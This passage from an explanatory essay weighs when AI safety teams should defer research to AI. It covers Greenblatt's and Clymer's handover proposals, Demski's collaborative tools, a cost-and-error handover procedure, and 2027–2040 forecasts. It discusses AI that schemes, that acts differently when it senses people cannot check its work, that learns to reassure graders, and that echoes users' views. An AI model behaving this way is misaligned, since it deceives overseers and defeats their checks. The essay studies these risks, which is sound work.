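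This arrangement wastes AI working time because people are slow. An AI that works at 50 times human speed loses the equivalent of 50 days of human work whenever it waits a day for a decision, unless it has something else to do. Greenblatt therefore expects human work to become uncompetitive quickly, and would move to full deference once AI was reliably improving its successors. People could still have a comparative advantage in strategy at that point, but the assignment rule counts only hours of work and omits the time AI spends waiting, which is most of the loss here.

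Greenblatt would defer to AI that is only slightly more capable than the minimum needed. He expects more capable AI to be more likely to scheme, harder to oversee, and more damaging if stolen or misused. He also doesn't think the extra speed would help much. If people need three months to prepare the handover, and AI then does work that would take people 20 months, the whole process takes four months at 20 times human speed and just over three at 500 times.

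The higher speed saves more time on a bigger job. Twenty years' worth of human work would take a year at the lower speed and about two weeks at the higher one. Greenblatt answers that the first AI could decide whether to hand over to a faster successor, after studying the question for longer than people could.

Several things could undermine the plan. Greenblatt mostly assumes that somebody has already dealt with scheming, which he considers a large part of the difficulty. The minimum capability needed for deference may also be dangerously high. Deference might require AI that learns from scarce data as well as top experts do, and such an AI could become vastly superhuman by training on far more data than any person sees in a lifetime. Greenblatt guesses that deference doesn't require this, but he isn't confident.

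Others object that safety researchers disagree so much about strategy that nobody knows whose judgement the AI should match. Greenblatt replies that the same problem would arise if people did the work. He thinks poor judgement within the range of thoughtful researchers might make progress several times slower, but would usually not be fatal. This reply answers those who want human researchers to do everything, but it is less reassuring to those who would rather not build the next system yet.

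### Training advisers

Joshua Clymer, another AI safety researcher, also wants people to work towards replacing themselves. In *How might we safely pass the buck to AI?* (2025), he predicts that human involvement will shrink gradually, so a lab may hand over control without noticing. He imagines a researcher whose agents complete 10,000 four-hour tasks a day. Reviewing each one for even a minute would take 167 hours, so the researcher's approval would mean very little.

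Clymer compares AI with the people it would replace, who also leak secrets and make mistakes. He argues that handing tasks over to AI improves safety if the AI is at least as capable as those people and its behaviour in tests is representative of its behaviour afterwards. He expects the second condition to be much harder to establish.

His companion essay, *Training AI to do alignment research we don’t already know how to do*, suggests training AI advisers by grading how they reach conclusions. Graders would look at how an agent responds to evidence and whether it spots the important uncertainties. They would avoid topics they have strong opinions about. For example, they might ask how student loans affect university enrolment instead of whether guns should be legal. Developers would train several agents in slightly different ways. If developers asked whether to release a model, the agents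 would do many months' worth of research, debate it and give a joint answer.

To test the method, developers could train agents only on data through 2020, then check whether the agents forecast later events better than people and rediscover major research results. For alignment, developers could withhold alignment research from 2020 to 2025.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, objected in the comments on Clymer's first essay that AI will learn whatever its graders reward. If the judges of an essay contest always give the prize to somebody who reassures them, an AI trained on their verdicts will learn to be reassuring. Clymer answered that people can recognise good ways of improving their beliefs even when their current beliefs are wrong. The judges in Yudkowsky's example might fail at this too, since people who dislike a conclusion can usually find fault with the reasoning.

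Another commenter asked why skill at tasks people can check should carry over to tasks they can't. A third compared the AI to a musician who is put in charge of an economy and wrecks it. The musician is sincerely kind and well-behaved but doesn't know how to run an economy.

A critic of the essay on advisers noted that AI might be able to tell original research from problems people already know how to evaluate, and that withholding enough knowledge to prevent this might severely weaken the AI. If the agents can tell the difference, passing the test on withheld research would still show that they can make discoveries, but it would be weaker evidence that they report honestly when nobody knows the answer.

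### Helping researchers instead

In *LLMs for Alignment Research*, Demski (2024) argued that full automation is the wrong goal. Demski, who does mathematical and philosophical work on alignment, found the Claude models of the time useful for programming but nearly useless for research. They agreed with whatever he said and repeated it back. He thought companies favoured autonomous AI partly because it is easier to train and imagine, and partly because it appeals to the people who control budgets.

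Demski proposed pairing safety researchers with engineers who would build tools for them. A researcher could highlight a bad passage, choose or write a correction, and preview how the AI's behaviour would change before making the correction permanent. The researcher would also need their own research programme. Demski warned that a team whose whole approach to alignment is to speed up alignment research with AI may lose track of what it is trying to speed up.

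This kind of help requires less of AI than deference does. In the discussion of Clymer's essay on advisers, Greenblatt said that AI without any interesting ideas could make safety work five to ten times faster if it could do week-long machine-learning tasks cheaply and quickly. A critic doubted that enough of the work consists of such tasks. Even if AI did its share instantly, it would have to do 80% of the work for a fivefold speedup and 90% for a tenfold one. The time people spend explaining what they want and fixing mistakes would raise those shares.

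Demski's evidence is old, and he admitted that he might be a better safety researcher than programmer, which would make AI seem more helpful with code. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, agents did not clearly benefit from people's directions, so a collaborative tool would probably have slowed them down. Demski's case for collaborative tools is stronger for conceptual work and for open-ended projects like the two on which Kirgis and colleagues' agents failed. A team could reasonably want agents for one task and Demski's tools for another.

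### A procedure for one task

On a team that interprets evaluation results, someone reads the scores and transcripts from a set of honesty tests and writes down what they show about the model. The procedure below is one way to decide when AI should take over this work. The steps labelled "synthesis" combine ideas from several sources and are not an established method.

| Step | What the team does | Origin |
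|---|---|---|
| Test | Give people and AI past cases with known answers | Published proposals |
| Run in parallel | Have both interpret new results independently | Published proposal |
| Set limits | Fix the error rate and checking time at which the task moves | Synthesis |
| Keep a sample | Have people do some cases from scratch | Synthesis |
| Plan the return | Decide in advance what would move the task back | Synthesis |

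For the first step, the team could use models that researchers deliberately trained to deceive, or old evaluations that later work confirmed or overturned. Bowkis and colleagues suggest giving agents and people the notes and code from a finished project and comparing how well they continue the work. The AI must not have seen the outcome in training, and both sides should get the same material and the same chance to revise.

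Known cases may be tidier than new ones, so the team should next have people and the AI do the same current work in parallel. Greenblatt suggests this where people would notice a failure before it did serious harm. Each side should write its verdict before seeing the other's, and a third reviewer should settle disagreements. The team can also measure how long people take to check the AI's interpretations.

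The third step combines opportunity cost with the price on risk from Banerjee and colleagues. AI should take over when

$$t_A V_A + c\,V_H + e_A D < t_H V_H + e_H D$$

Here $t_A$ and $t_H$ are the hours AI and a person need, $V_A$ and $V_H$ are what those hours are worth in their best other use, and $c$ is the human time spent checking. The error rates are $e_A$ for AI after the check and $e_H$ for people, and $D$ is the value lost when an interpretation is wrong.

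Suppose a person needs five hours for an interpretation and is wrong 10% of the time. The AI needs half an hour, and its work is still wrong 12% of the time after a person spends an hour checking it. If human time is worth $150 an hour and AI time $4, moving the task to the AI saves $598 per interpretation but adds two percentage points of error. The task should move if a mistake costs less than $29,900. If a mistake costs $20,000, the AI should keep the task as long as checking takes less than about 2.3 hours.

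These limits depend on what else people could be doing. If their time were worth $600 an hour elsewhere, the task should move to AI as long as a mistake cost less than about $120,000. Because of comparative advantage, a team with better uses for its people should hand tasks to AI sooner, even if its AI is no better than another team's.

Error rates are hard to measure precisely, however. An AI that gets 12 out of 100 known cases wrong could have a true error rate anywhere from about 7% to 20%. A cautious team would assume 20% and move the task only if a mistake costs less than about $6,000. Routine evaluations might qualify, but an evaluation that could decide a release almost certainly wouldn't. The team should choose its limits before it sees the results, when it has less reason to change them.

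After the move, people still need to do some of the work. If the team handles 400 interpretations a month, people could do a random 20 of them from scratch. This would take 100 of the 1,600 hours that the move saves. It would keep people in practice and might reveal kinds of failure that the old cases don't contain.

To track the error rate, the team could also mix 20 known cases into the AI's work each month and take the task back if the AI gets six or more wrong. With a true error rate of 12%, this would cause a false alarm in about 3% of months. But if the error rate doubled, the team would have only about a one-in-three chance of noticing each month, so noticing would take three months on average. With 60 known cases and a threshold of 13 or more errors, the team would have about a 70% chance of noticing in the first month, with no more false alarms.

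The task should return to parallel running if either the interpreting model or the model under evaluation is replaced with a new one, or if checking time rises above the limit.

Returning tasks to people works only while people can still do them. Greenblatt would have the AI itself keep reassessing whether people should defer to it, and end that deference if people would do better. He adds that once AI is better than people at repairing its own mistakes, and nobody can slow down, ending deference may only make things worse.

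### Tasks without known answers

The procedure fails at the first step if nobody knows the answers to any past cases. No lab has a record of superintelligent systems it judged safe and whether each judgment was right. Many decisions about which research agenda to fund also lack past cases with known answers.

The supply of usable cases shrinks as models train on more recent research. Bowkis and colleagues suggest testing weaker models, whose earlier training cut-off dates leave more results to predict. But the team then has to assume that the newest model behaves like an older one if it wants to hand the newest model a task.

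Greenblatt suggests several ways to get closer. Developers could test whether AI reproduces or improves on conceptual AI research that some organisations have never published. They could also measure AI's performance on tasks that are progressively harder to check, and extend the trend. If its error rate were 5% on work that takes an expert a day to check, 7% on work that takes a week and 10% on work that takes a month, the next step might be 14%. Nobody could confirm that estimate without doing the checking, and the trend would break if the AI behaved differently when it detected that people couldn't check its work.

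Longer trials don't solve the problem either. If AI would work for five months after a handover, developers could first run a one-month trial. At 50 times human speed, one copy of the AI would do about four years of human work in that month. Greenblatt thinks the main difficulty is that in some fields, people would need many months or years to tell whether the work was any good.

Sometimes a team can split a task between AI and people. In a safety assessment, AI could check the statistics and look for results that contradict each other, since it can be tested on both jobs using cases with known answers. People would still decide how far the evidence applies to the new system. Nobody has measured how well people or AI make that kind of judgment, so the team can't justify the choice by saying people are better at it. The team has to give one of the reasons for keeping a decision with people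 regardless of skill, or accept that it is guessing. For strategic decisions that nobody can test, Greenblatt would have people stay in charge temporarily and accept the delay.

### Dates for planning

OpenAI aims to have a full automated researcher by March 2028. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expect an even stronger system sooner. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (10 November 2026), they predict that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. Before this update, even the most bullish of them gave it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

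Lifland and colleagues changed their minds mainly because METR had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate (range 1.3 to 3 times), with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI. Lifland and colleagues published in a hurry and acknowledged that their modelling might contain errors, though they thought these were unlikely to change the main conclusion.

Ege Erdil, who co-wrote *Life after work*, expects a longer wait. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, which the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published in November 2026, Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. His median date for full automation was 2040.

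The milestone that Lifland and colleagues forecast wouldn't by itself mean that people should stop working. They define it roughly as the point at which a company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers without AI. The first AI in the two-task example already passes a test of this kind. It produced 18.2 findings in ten hours and a person produced five, but together they produced 27.3.

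A team has time for about four three-month trials between December 2026 and the end of 2027. If Lifland and colleagues are right, it should begin with tasks for which known cases already exist, because it may not have time to build cases for the others. If Erdil is right, a team that handed everything over in 2027 because of a forecast could rely on AI for more than a decade to do work that its people would have done better. It is safer to move a task based on measured error rates and checking times than on a date. Collecting the known cases needed for these measurements takes time, so a team should start now whichever forecast it believes.
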